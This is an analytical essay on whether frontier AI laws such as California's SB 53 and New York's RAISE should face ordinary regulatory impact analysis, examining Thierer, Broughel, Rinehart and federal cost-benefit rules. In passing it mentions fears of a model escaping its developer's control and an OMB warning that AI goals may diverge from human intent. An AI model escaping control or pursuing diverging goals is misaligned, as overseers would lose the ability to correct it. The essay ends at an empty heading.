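# The demand for ordinary regulatory impact analysis of frontier AI rules: Thierer, Mercatus, R Street, Cato and the Abundance Institute

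## What a regulatory impact analysis is and who wants one for AI

Since 2023 American legislators have proposed, and in a few states passed, laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These laws require developers to take steps such as publishing a safety plan, reporting dangerous incidents or submitting to audits. Supporters mostly worry about rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A group of free-market policy writers, the best known of whom is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, objects that nobody has shown such harms to be likely enough to justify restrictions in advance. They want frontier AI rules to pass the test that the US government already applies to other costly regulation.

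That test is a regulatory impact analysis, a study an agency does before it adopts a rule. The agency states the problem, compares alternatives and estimates the costs and benefits of each. Cost-benefit analysis is the part that compares those costs and benefits in money. People often use the two names interchangeably, but an agency can describe a problem and compare alternatives even for a harm it doesn't know how to price.

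### What federal agencies must do

The duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. Agencies must first identify the problem and ask whether it needs a rule. If it does, they should choose the approach with the largest net benefits, weighing safety, public health, distributive effects and equity, among other things. Agencies must do the full analysis for "economically significant" rules, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. They send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA can ask for changes or send the rule back.

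President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, in an order that President Trump has since revoked, according to EPI's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. The lower threshold was in use in July 2026, when CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted 345 economically significant rules in the federal pipeline, up from 243 in the spring 2025 agenda. The threshold also applies to deregulatory rules, and CEI, a free-market group, attributed the increase to deregulation, since agencies often need a new rule to repeal an old one.

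OMB's Circular A-4 is the manual for the analysis, and it has two relevant versions, from 2003 and 2023. Under the 2003 version, an agency reports expected values. It multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss counts as $1 million. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, it must also present a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty. It may show worst-case figures next to the expected value, but only with a clear rationale. If there is too little scientific evidence to support any probabilities, the agency may describe several plausible scenarios without assigning probabilities to them, along with any evidence that helps readers judge which is most credible. It can also use break-even analysis, which calculates how large a rule's benefits would have to be to cover its costs.

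The 2023 revision kept this basic approach and gave agencies more room to allow for risk aversion. A householder who pays $1,200 to insure against an expected loss of $1,000 is risk-averse. The 2003 text generally lets agencies assume that people are not risk-averse. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the better-known changes, which were a 2% discount rate, a recommendation to consider weighting costs and benefits by who receives them, and a global point of view. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future gains and losses. The 2003 version uses 7% and 3%. At 7%, $100 of harm avoided fifty years from now counts for about $3; at 3% it counts for $23, and at 2% for $37. The choice of rate matters less to people who expect the danger within a decade, since over ten years the same $100 shrinks only to $51, $74 or $82. They may care more about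 which countries the analysis covers. The 2003 version centres on citizens and residents of the United States and reports foreign effects separately, which is poorly suited to a catastrophe that would cross borders.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. Section 6(b) of the White House's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Cordes (2026), an economist who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, confirms the reinstatement in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He thinks the 2003 text remains useful but needed some of the updating. The same order contains a "ten-for-one" rule, under which an agency that issues one new regulation must find ten to eliminate. This differs from a cost-benefit test because the agency must find the ten even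 if the new regulation's benefits far exceed its costs.

### Whom the duty binds

The order and the circular are instructions from the president and the president's budget office to federal agencies, so they do not bind Congress or state legislatures. Even independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, did not have to submit their rules to OIRA until an order of February 2025 included them. Congress can pass a law with no impact analysis. The closest thing it has is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what a bill would cost the government and, for some bills, private firms, but that estimate does not weigh the benefits to society. California and New York ask their own agencies for impact statements when those agencies write regulations, so a state office that issues detailed rules under an AI statute might have to produce one, although the legislators who passed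 the statute did not.

The binding frontier AI rules in the United States are mostly state statutes, and state statutes have never required a federal impact analysis, whether they cover AI, chemicals or banking. So the request to treat AI like everything else is partly a request for something new. Its advocates can reply that the reasons for analyzing a rule before adopting it do not depend on who writes the rule. That seems right, but it is an argument for extending the practice to legislatures, which has to be defended separately.

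Federal action in 2026 has mostly fallen outside the duty too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the White House considered a mandatory government review of the most capable models before release. This followed the restricted release in April of Mythos, an Anthropic model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The June order set up only a voluntary framework, which is not a rule. That would change if Congress passed a frontier AI law and left the details to, say, the Commerce Department. Even then the full analysis might not be compulsory, because the annual effect of a publishing duty on a handful of companies could be far below $100 million unless the department also counted the harm avoided or the AI benefits delayed.

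### The two state laws in dispute

Most of the argument concerns California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. They must also disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

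New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Much of the commentary on RAISE was written between its passage and its signing, and concerns the earlier text, which never became law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as finally enacted |
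|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing cost; also models distilled from these (trained on their outputs) for $5 million or more | As in SB 53 |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $500 million a year | None | $500 million a year |
| Scale of harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
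| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on release was the only provision in either law that could have kept a finished model off the market, so it came closest to the kind of precaution Thierer attacks. According to CSIS, the initial version of RAISE also included compulsory third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections, but both were removed before the end. Illinois, by contrast, made outside evaluation compulsory in its 2026 bill, SB 315. Overall, CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice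 became law. An analyst would therefore have smaller costs and benefits to weigh than the rhetoric suggests. Requiring these companies to publish a plan that most of them already write should cost them little and may not change their behaviour much.

Few models are in scope. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three above the 10²⁶ threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

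The Trump administration wants Congress to replace these laws with a light national standard. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal statute.

### OMB's 2020 guidance on AI

The federal government has told agencies in writing how to apply the ordinary test to AI only once, in November 2020, when OMB director Russell Vought sent every agency, including independent commissions, memo M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Free-market writers most like its warning against precaution, in which OMB told regulators not to hold AI to an "impossibly high standard" that would deny society the technology's benefits. OMB approved of narrow, evidence-based rules against "specific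 and identifiable risks". It also told agencies to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If the AI lowers a risk that people already bear, regulators should presumably allow it.

An appendix sets out the analysis step by step. The agency explains why a rule is needed, for example because of a market failure or a threat to national security, and checks whether federal, state or local law already deals with the problem. It then estimates the benefits and costs of each alternative, in physical units such as accidents avoided as well as in dollars, and describes whatever it cannot quantify.

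The memo is more balanced than its line about precaution suggests. OMB told agencies to let the size of the possible consequences guide their level of regulatory effort, and to expect some risk from "not knowing what is currently unknown". It also warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which is close to what safety researchers now call misalignment. OMB thought existing approaches to risk were still relevant to this, though AI might place new demands on them.

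The memo is of limited use in the present dispute because it focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do specialised tasks, and a frontier model is close to the opposite. Agencies also seem to have done little with it. OMB asked them for plans by May 2021, but a new administration was in office by then, and the Department of Energy states on its *M-21-06* (2021) page only that it has "no information" in response. OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the memo. For its review *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit office, searched the memo and two other guidance documents for current federal AI requirements.

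### The advocates and their terms

When the draft of this guidance came out, The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House’s AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* (2020) called it a clear win for "permissionless innovation". The phrase, which is the title of Thierer's best-known book, means that by default people may build and use new technology without prior approval, and society deals with most problems as they appear. The default gives way if someone makes a strong case that a technology will do serious harm. Thierer supports precaution only against harms that meet several conditions, including being probable, immediate and catastrophic.

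He contrasts this default with the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The principle has weaker and stronger forms, and a decisive objection to a strong form may have little force against a weak one. Governments adopted a weaker form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That wording already includes a cost test. Stronger forms require innovators to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

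Thierer has worked at several of the organisations that make the case for regulatory impact analysis of AI rules. According to his Mercatus Center profile, he was a senior research fellow there from 2010 to 2022 and, before that, director of telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute. Before moving to R Street, he filed a public comment on the OMB guidance under the title "OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance".

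Mercatus, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, has the longest record on impact analysis. Its scholars developed the Regulatory Report Card, which scores the quality of agencies' analyses, and many agencies have scored badly. Others have since adopted the method. *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* uses it to track the Treasury, which "would undoubtedly fail a strict application" for the years before a 2018 agreement on reviewing its tax rules. In the AI debate, Mercatus can fairly claim to hold every regulator to the same standard, but its own grades suggest that ordinary impact analysis, as agencies practise it, is often poor.

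The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, favored "voluntary approaches, flexibility in implementation, and industry collaboration" over prescriptive mandates in its October 2025 comments to the federal government. Most of the comments covered existing rules that hold AI back in energy, vehicles, cybersecurity and copyright. They also described AI security as a precondition for American leadership in AI.

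Cato, a libertarian think tank, has addressed regulatory review in general. Its *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders* (2024) urged the incoming president to revoke Biden's changes to regulatory review and return to Executive Order 12866 as it stood before them, which Trump soon did. The Abundance Institute is a younger nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, is a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission.

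## The case for requiring evidence of harm before frontier AI rules

Thierer called for benefit-cost analysis of technology rules long before the dispute over frontier AI. In a 2013 law review article, he proposed it for digital privacy, where people disagree even about what counts as harm. His book *Permissionless Innovation* then argued for light regulation of new technology in general. He applied the argument to AI most fully in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog.

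The argument is roughly that the law should permit new technology by default, and that blocking it also harms everyone who would have benefited. Supporters add that existing law usually gives people a remedy when a product hurts them, and that regulators are bad at predicting which products will. They conclude that whoever wants a new restriction should have to show the harm first.

### Why the burden falls on the regulator

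Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, borrows the principle "innocent until proven guilty" from criminal law and supports it with the history of American communications. For most of the twentieth century, broadcasters and telephone companies needed government permission to operate, and he blames federal licensing policy for the failure of DuMont, a would-be national television network, in the 1950s. Computing was "born free" in that Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no permit to sell a new computer or program, and Thierer thinks this freedom explains much of America's lead in digital technology.

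Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Applying the same presumption to technology assumes that restricting a safe product is usually worse than allowing a dangerous one. That is plausible for most software, since a company can withdraw a bad app. Supporters of frontier rules deny that this assumption holds for the most capable models.

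The claim that delay has victims is about opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years, and Broughel thinks the delay led to countless deaths in poor countries. Thierer's favourite example is nuclear power. Precaution went badly in these cases, but a fair tally would also include thalidomide, which an American drug reviewer refused to approve in the early 1960s while it was causing birth defects elsewhere. Still, the general point seems right. Politicians are likely to give too little weight to the patients who would have lived if a treatment had arrived sooner, because nobody can name those patients.

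Thierer lists lawsuits for injury, class actions, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection as existing legal remedies. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Thierer (2025) quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which has told companies that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. Most of these remedies come after the injury. They deter a company only if victims can trace the harm to it and it can pay. The largest developers could pay damages of around $1 billion, the figure SB 53 uses, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

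Thierer argues that precautionary rules restrict things that would have been harmless and overlook problems that nobody anticipated, which people discover only by using the technology. He quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who described mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Trial and error is an excellent way to learn, but only if people can recover from the errors. Thierer accepts that nuclear and chemical technologies need limits because their misuse could be so grave.

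He concludes that critics who think an AI system is risky "need to prove it using risk analysis techniques" that weigh costs and benefits. Others also put the burden of proof on critics. Frazier (2026), a legal scholar who often writes with Thierer, wants government to let technology spread and then "address proven harms". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper*, an agenda for Congress, favours action where someone has demonstrated that existing laws fall short.

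Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, so an outsider who must prove a danger may need access that only a disclosure or reporting rule would give. The argument for requiring evidence of harm is therefore stronger against a ban or a licence than against a rule whose main purpose is to produce evidence.

### The threshold for precaution

In a 2025 R Street Institute interview, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer said the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His 2022 essay has nearly the same list with "or" in place of "and", plus harms "directly threatening to life and limb". The "or" version would cover a harm that is merely probable and almost any dangerous machine, while hardly anything would meet the "and" version. His examples suggest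 that he doesn't apply the strict version consistently. He thinks killer robots already meet the test and that some police profiling algorithms may, although biased profiling, however serious, is not a catastrophe in the usual sense.

The strict version excludes improbable disasters by definition. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency would record an expected loss of $50 billion. A rule that cost $1 billion and halved the chance would pass easily, with an expected benefit of $25 billion. Under Thierer's threshold, the same danger would not justify the rule, because 1% is not "highly probable". The threshold is therefore harder to pass than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and requiring it is inconsistent with asking for frontier AI to be treated like other regulated activities.

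In the essay, though, Thierer reserves it for "the most extreme precautionary controls". These include a ban on releasing models, such as the one New York dropped from RAISE, but they don't obviously include a duty to publish a safety plan.

Broughel's exception is looser. He thinks strict oversight can make sense when a risk is devastating, irreversible and "fairly likely", even if the harm isn't immediate. For example, he would consider it reasonable to legally limit access to certain AI software if it would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. Many supporters of frontier rules fear something close to this, so on this risk they disagree with him mostly about how likely it is.

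Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that global bans or mass surveillance of computing could create greater dangers than those they address, for example by causing hostility between nations or depriving people of technology that reduces other risks. He also expects most countries to refuse a pause while their rivals keep building.

### Broughel's four steps, applied to audits

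*Rules for Robots* gives the most complete version of the procedure. Broughel, an economist, wrote the paper for CEI in 2023, drawing on Executive Order 12866, the 2003 circular and earlier work at Mercatus. In his version, the analyst shows that a problem exists, defines the desired outcome, lists alternatives and ranks them. Broughel applies these steps to legislation as well as agency rules, so they would cover AI statutes. They could be used, for example, to assess compulsory outside audits of frontier models like those in the Illinois bill.

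Broughel wants an analyst to demonstrate a problem by identifying a market or government failure, proving that it is systemic, and offering a theory of its cause supported by evidence. The theory is easy to supply for audits. A developer bears only part of the loss if its model helps someone cause a disaster, so it may test too little, and outsiders can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one. Evidence is harder to find because there is no series of past catastrophes to count. The analyst would have to use indirect signs, such as dangerous abilities that a developer's own tests missed or safety claims that turned out to be false. Broughel rejects arguments built on isolated examples, so a few such cases might not satisfy him.

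The regulator has to be able to measure the outcome. The number of serious flaws that auditors find before release and that the developer had missed might be a better measure than "no catastrophe", since most years would pass without a catastrophe even if there were no audits.

Broughel complains that regulators often analyse only the policy they have already chosen. His list of alternatives starts with no action, which is also the baseline, followed by deregulation, self-regulation, voluntary standards, existing law and then new rules. Among new rules, he prefers disclosure to direct control and registration to licensing, and he favours lighter duties for small firms.

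Some testing of frontier models would happen even without a new rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has voluntary testing agreements with most frontier developers, and SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An impact analysis of an audit rule should count only what the rule adds to this. SB 53 does fairly well by Broughel's list because it relies on disclosure, requires no licence and spares smaller companies the main duties. He would still want to check its burden, since he warns that disclosure can become costly when it involves intrusive audits or exposes proprietary information.

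He offers three ways to rank the alternatives, including cost-benefit analysis, which he admits becomes difficult for existential risks, and cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of reaching an agreed goal. To use invented figures, suppose audits cost $40 million a year and catch eight serious flaws that everyone would otherwise miss, while a larger CAISI programme costs $10 million and catches five. Audits then cost $5 million per flaw and the CAISI programme $2 million, but the three extra flaws that audits catch cost $10 million each. Whether catching them is worth that price depends on the damage a missed flaw could do.

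Risk-risk analysis also counts the dangers that the rule itself creates. For example, auditors need access to models, which gives thieves more people to target, and a delayed release might keep a useful security tool from defenders.

Audit requirements could pass or fail this procedure, depending on the evidence. Broughel is far more hostile to licensing, and he thinks any proposal that makes firms ask permission before entering a market deserves "extreme skepticism" unless its advocates can show a clear path to success and protect small firms and open-source developers.

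### Who asks for a formal analysis

Among these advocates, Broughel makes the full demand. The International Center for Law & Economics, an allied group, similarly wants agencies to include "formal innovation-impact assessments" in their cost-benefit analysis of AI rules, with estimates of the effects on market entry, competition and American competitiveness. It also wants the rules to expire unless renewed. Thierer was less specific in his 2025 testimony, which asked Congress to subject existing and new federal policies to "strict cost-benefit analysis to ensure they minimize burdens on innovation". Minimizing burdens is an odd goal for cost-benefit analysis, because a rule with heavy burdens can still have the largest net benefit.

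Thierer also accepted more oversight in that testimony than his language about "red tape" would suggest. He wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, but he wanted NIST and CAISI to oversee frontier safety and security, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. He argued that federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that states lack. He was also open to new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, so a national version of SB 53 would seem to fit his position. Broughel might be less comfortable with this arrangement, since he wants Congress to settle the hard questions itself instead of passing a vague safety law and leaving the details to regulators.

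The others mostly argue that particular rules would do more harm than good. Chilson (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee in a personal capacity rather than for the Abundance Institute, argued on competition grounds that regulation, and even the threat of it, holds back disruptive companies. He concluded that policymakers should clear old barriers and resist "the impulse to raise new ones". An agency could follow this presumption against rules without doing any analysis.

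Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, opposed drug-style licensing of AI in a 2026 Washington Examiner article, *If the administration panics at every AI advance*. Some Trump officials had proposed such licensing after the release of Mythos and similar models. Londoño preferred NIST's voluntary guidelines and CAISI's testing agreements, which he thought gave some independent check on companies' safety claims. He didn't ask for an impact analysis. His main evidence was the internet, whose uses no regulator had predicted thirty years earlier.

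Besides their work on impact analysis, Mercatus scholars write general commentary on AI policy. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Truth on the Market, 2026), one of them responded to the White House's recommendations to Congress and favoured a workable federal privacy standard and tax changes to help employers train workers in AI.

### How they used the argument in 2026

In June the federal government gave these critics an unusually good example of what they oppose. It invoked export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Mythos and its toned-down consumer version, Claude Fable 5. Americans could in theory still use the models, but Anthropic had to disable both for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026) called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban". Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is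 back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026) reports that the government reversed the order about two weeks later.

In a joint response quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), Chilson and Thierer predicted that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies slow down new releases and deprive the public of powerful tools. Thierer accused Anthropic of having "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" but still called the action a significant escalation, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). They deserve credit for defending a company whose policy views they dislike.

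Their complaint was mainly about unpredictability and the lack of reasons, and even a short impact analysis would have helped with both. The government presumably had no duty to do one, since the order covered one company's models and was not a general rule. The episode also complicates Broughel's "no action" baseline. With no settled frontier rule in place, the government improvised a harsh order when it became alarmed. The baseline should include some chance of that happening again, which favours adopting a clear rule in advance.

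The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle. It would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), predicting damage to growth, competition, national security and free speech. To show the stakes, they cited a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure measures investment, and the loss from a pause could be much smaller or larger. Investors would put some of the money to other uses, but the forgone benefits of AI could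 exceed the infrastructure spending.

The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted investigations and subpoenas instead of a comprehensive federal law, and a growing and more expensive patchwork of state rules. He expected that growth in rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robotics, none of which are frontier rules in the sense of SB 53. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño was more hopeful and saw an opening for "sensible, light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns", because any bill has to survive a presidential veto.

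### Applying the same test to preemption

Federal preemption is a major policy choice, since it would remove whatever protection state laws give and spare companies the cost of following several sets of rules. If a state legislature should do an impact analysis before passing a law like SB 53, Congress should presumably do one before preempting it.

Thierer did not offer such an analysis in his testimony. He told Congress to preempt state frontier rules because their costs "would outweigh any local benefits", but he estimated neither the benefits of those rules nor the net effect of removing them. A footnote cites Will Rinehart's estimates of what AI bills might cost. Thierer's evidence of a problem was largely a count of bills, with more than 1,000 nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most bills never become law, and many of these have nothing to do with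 frontier models. The state rules for frontier developers seem to differ little, since RAISE as enacted is close to SB 53. Thierer did cover part of Broughel's third step by comparing some alternatives, including a temporary moratorium on state rules and waiting for courts to strike down the worst of them.

Other advocates rely on analogy. When Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework for frontier AI, Londoño (2026) said in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that such a law could help consumers and industry but must be "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of state laws had proved costly and self-defeating for other digital technologies. The R Street Institute likewise urged the House in 2025 to extend the "winning policy formula" of the 1990s internet. The internet flourished under light federal rules, but that one case doesn't show how much a second state's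 incident-reporting deadline costs a company with over $500 million in revenue.

An advocate could reply that preemption removes restrictions, so it shouldn't carry the burden of proof that falls on people who impose them. That follows from permissionless innovation but not from ordinary regulatory practice, in which an agency has to analyse a costly deregulatory rule just as it would a new restriction. Broughel's framework likewise includes deregulation among the alternatives that the analyst must support with a theory and evidence.

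A serious analysis would also have to specify what would replace the state laws. If Congress preempted them and gave CAISI the authority and money that Thierer suggested, the public might lose little and could gain a more expert regulator. If Congress preempted them without replacing them, companies would save the cost of reporting serious incidents, but officials would stop receiving the reports.

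## What is known about the costs of the rules and the harms they target

Thierer's claim that state frontier rules would cost more than they are worth needs figures for both costs and benefits. Thierer warned that state AI rules could turn out even more costly and confusing than the European Union's, citing two articles by Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Most of the figures in those articles concern rules for ordinary businesses, and the few that concern frontier developers are small.

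### Asking language models about paperwork

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours of work a rule would take in its first year and each later year. He compared their answers with official estimates for two California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule on large AI models. He later used a similar method on New York's RAISE bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (City Journal, 2025).

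| Rule | Who would have to comply | Official estimate per firm, first year | Language models' estimates, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 120 hours | 90 to 580 hours |
| California automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | 240 to 360 hours | 80 to 730 hours |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Up to 15 companies | 333 hours | 280 to 1,140 hours |
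| New York's RAISE bill | A few frontier developers | None given | 1,070 to 2,810 hours |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. His results support this fairly well for the years after the first. For example, all three models' estimates for California's risk assessments were at least 40 hours a year in that period, while the official range was 18 to 36. The first-year results are mixed. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's estimate of 380 hours was close to it, and only Claude's was far above it.

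Rinehart has good reasons to distrust official estimates. He cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 of them, in which 76 never converted hours into dollars, one was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (Rinehart 2025), his testimony to Congress, adds the example of Colorado's law on automated decisions. The state first expected to carry out the law within existing budgets, raised its estimate to nearly $650,000 a year just before passage, and later expected to spend between $2.5 million and $5 million.

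But the language model's answers are also guesses. Rinehart did not check them against any company's records, and he calls all of the estimates "heroic". He suggested that Congress try the method in a pilot project at the Congressional Budget Office. That seems worth doing if someone tests the guesses against real data. Such data should now exist, because developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026 and could report how long the work took.

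### What happened to the federal reporting rule

The federal rule is the closest thing to a frontier AI rule that has gone through the ordinary regulatory process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed it in September 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or had a very large computing cluster. BIS would then have sent questions about security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

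BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart's figure of 333 hours per company comes from dividing 5,000 by 15, so it is the lowest the official estimate allows. If only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's 1,140. The apparent gap between BIS and Claude may therefore come from the number of companies rather than from BIS underestimating the work.

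BIS did not convert its estimate of 5,000 hours a year into dollars or estimate the rule's benefits. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers used in California's assessment of its privacy rules, those hours would cost the whole industry about $503,000 a year. Several trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told BIS that its estimate was far too low. The highest figure Rinehart quotes came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought reporting could cost a company up to $815,500 a year. Even if 15 companies paid that much, the total would be about $12 million, well below the level at which an agency must do a full impact analysis.

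The rule never took effect. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on his first day in office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described this as an immediate halt to the order's main safety and transparency requirements for developers. The rule is not among the Commerce Department's completed actions in the government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025, so the department seems to have let it lapse without formally withdrawing it, at least by September 2025.

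BIS collected some of this information once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024. It could have asked the companies how many hours the survey took, which would have been better evidence than its own estimate or a chatbot's.

### The cost of RAISE to a frontier developer

At the same lawyer's wage, the top estimate for RAISE of 2,810 hours comes to about $283,000. The bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, so this is at most 0.3% of what such a company had already spent. The models' estimates for later years ranged from 280 to 1,600 hours. With the top estimate for each year and a 2% discount rate, ten years of compliance would cost about $1.6 million. If the company hired outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour for all the work, the first year would cost $2.8 million, or under 3% of the training threshold.

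Rinehart's estimate probably overstates the hours that the final law will require, since the text he described still included third-party audits.

Paperwork estimates leave out delay, which could be the largest cost. If a rule held back for one week a model that would earn its developer $5 billion a year, the developer would lose about $96 million in revenue, some 340 times the highest paperwork estimate. Society would lose less than that, since many customers would use an older model or a rival's in the meantime, but it could also lose benefits that revenue doesn't measure. Delay matters most for a ban on release like the one New York dropped. Neither SB 53 nor the final version of RAISE makes a company wait for the state's approval.

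### An apparent error in the ten-year totals

Rinehart's cost totals for California's privacy rules are the figures most likely to alarm a legislator, but they appear to be ten times too high. He estimated that over ten years the risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion and the rules on automated decisions $18 billion to $28 billion.

He quotes the inputs from the state's own assessment. The risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and between $31 million and $62 million in each later year. At his discount rate of 2%, a payment of $1 a year for nine years is worth about $8.16 today, so the calculation is:

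- Low: $207 million + ($31 million × 8.16) = $460 million
- High: $207 million + ($62 million × 8.16) = $713 million

The automated-decision rules would cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards, for a total of $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. Starting the discounting slightly earlier or later changes these results by only about 2%. The same factor of ten seems to affect his other totals, including those based on the language models' estimates of hours. For example, he reports that Claude's and Grok's estimates imply a cost of $47 billion to $74 billion for the risk assessments, but multiplying their hours by the official wage and the full number of businesses gives roughly $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

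AEI's copy of the article still had the larger totals in July 2026. The error doesn't affect the hours or Rinehart's point that the models' cost estimates were higher than the state's, but it changes the impression readers would get from Thierer's footnote.

The other article in that footnote, Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), has a similar problem. It estimates that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that did not pass, would have cost most firms $2 million to $6 million each over a decade, with a highest estimate of $8.3 million. The highest first-year cost it reports is $132,000. Even if each of the ten years cost twice that, the total would be about $2.6 million, less than a third of the highest estimate.

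We can learn little about frontier rules from these California measures, which cover banks, employers, landlords and shops that use software to make decisions about people. Their totals are large because tens of thousands of businesses would have to comply, whereas SB 53 and RAISE apply to a handful of very large companies.

### Lost innovation

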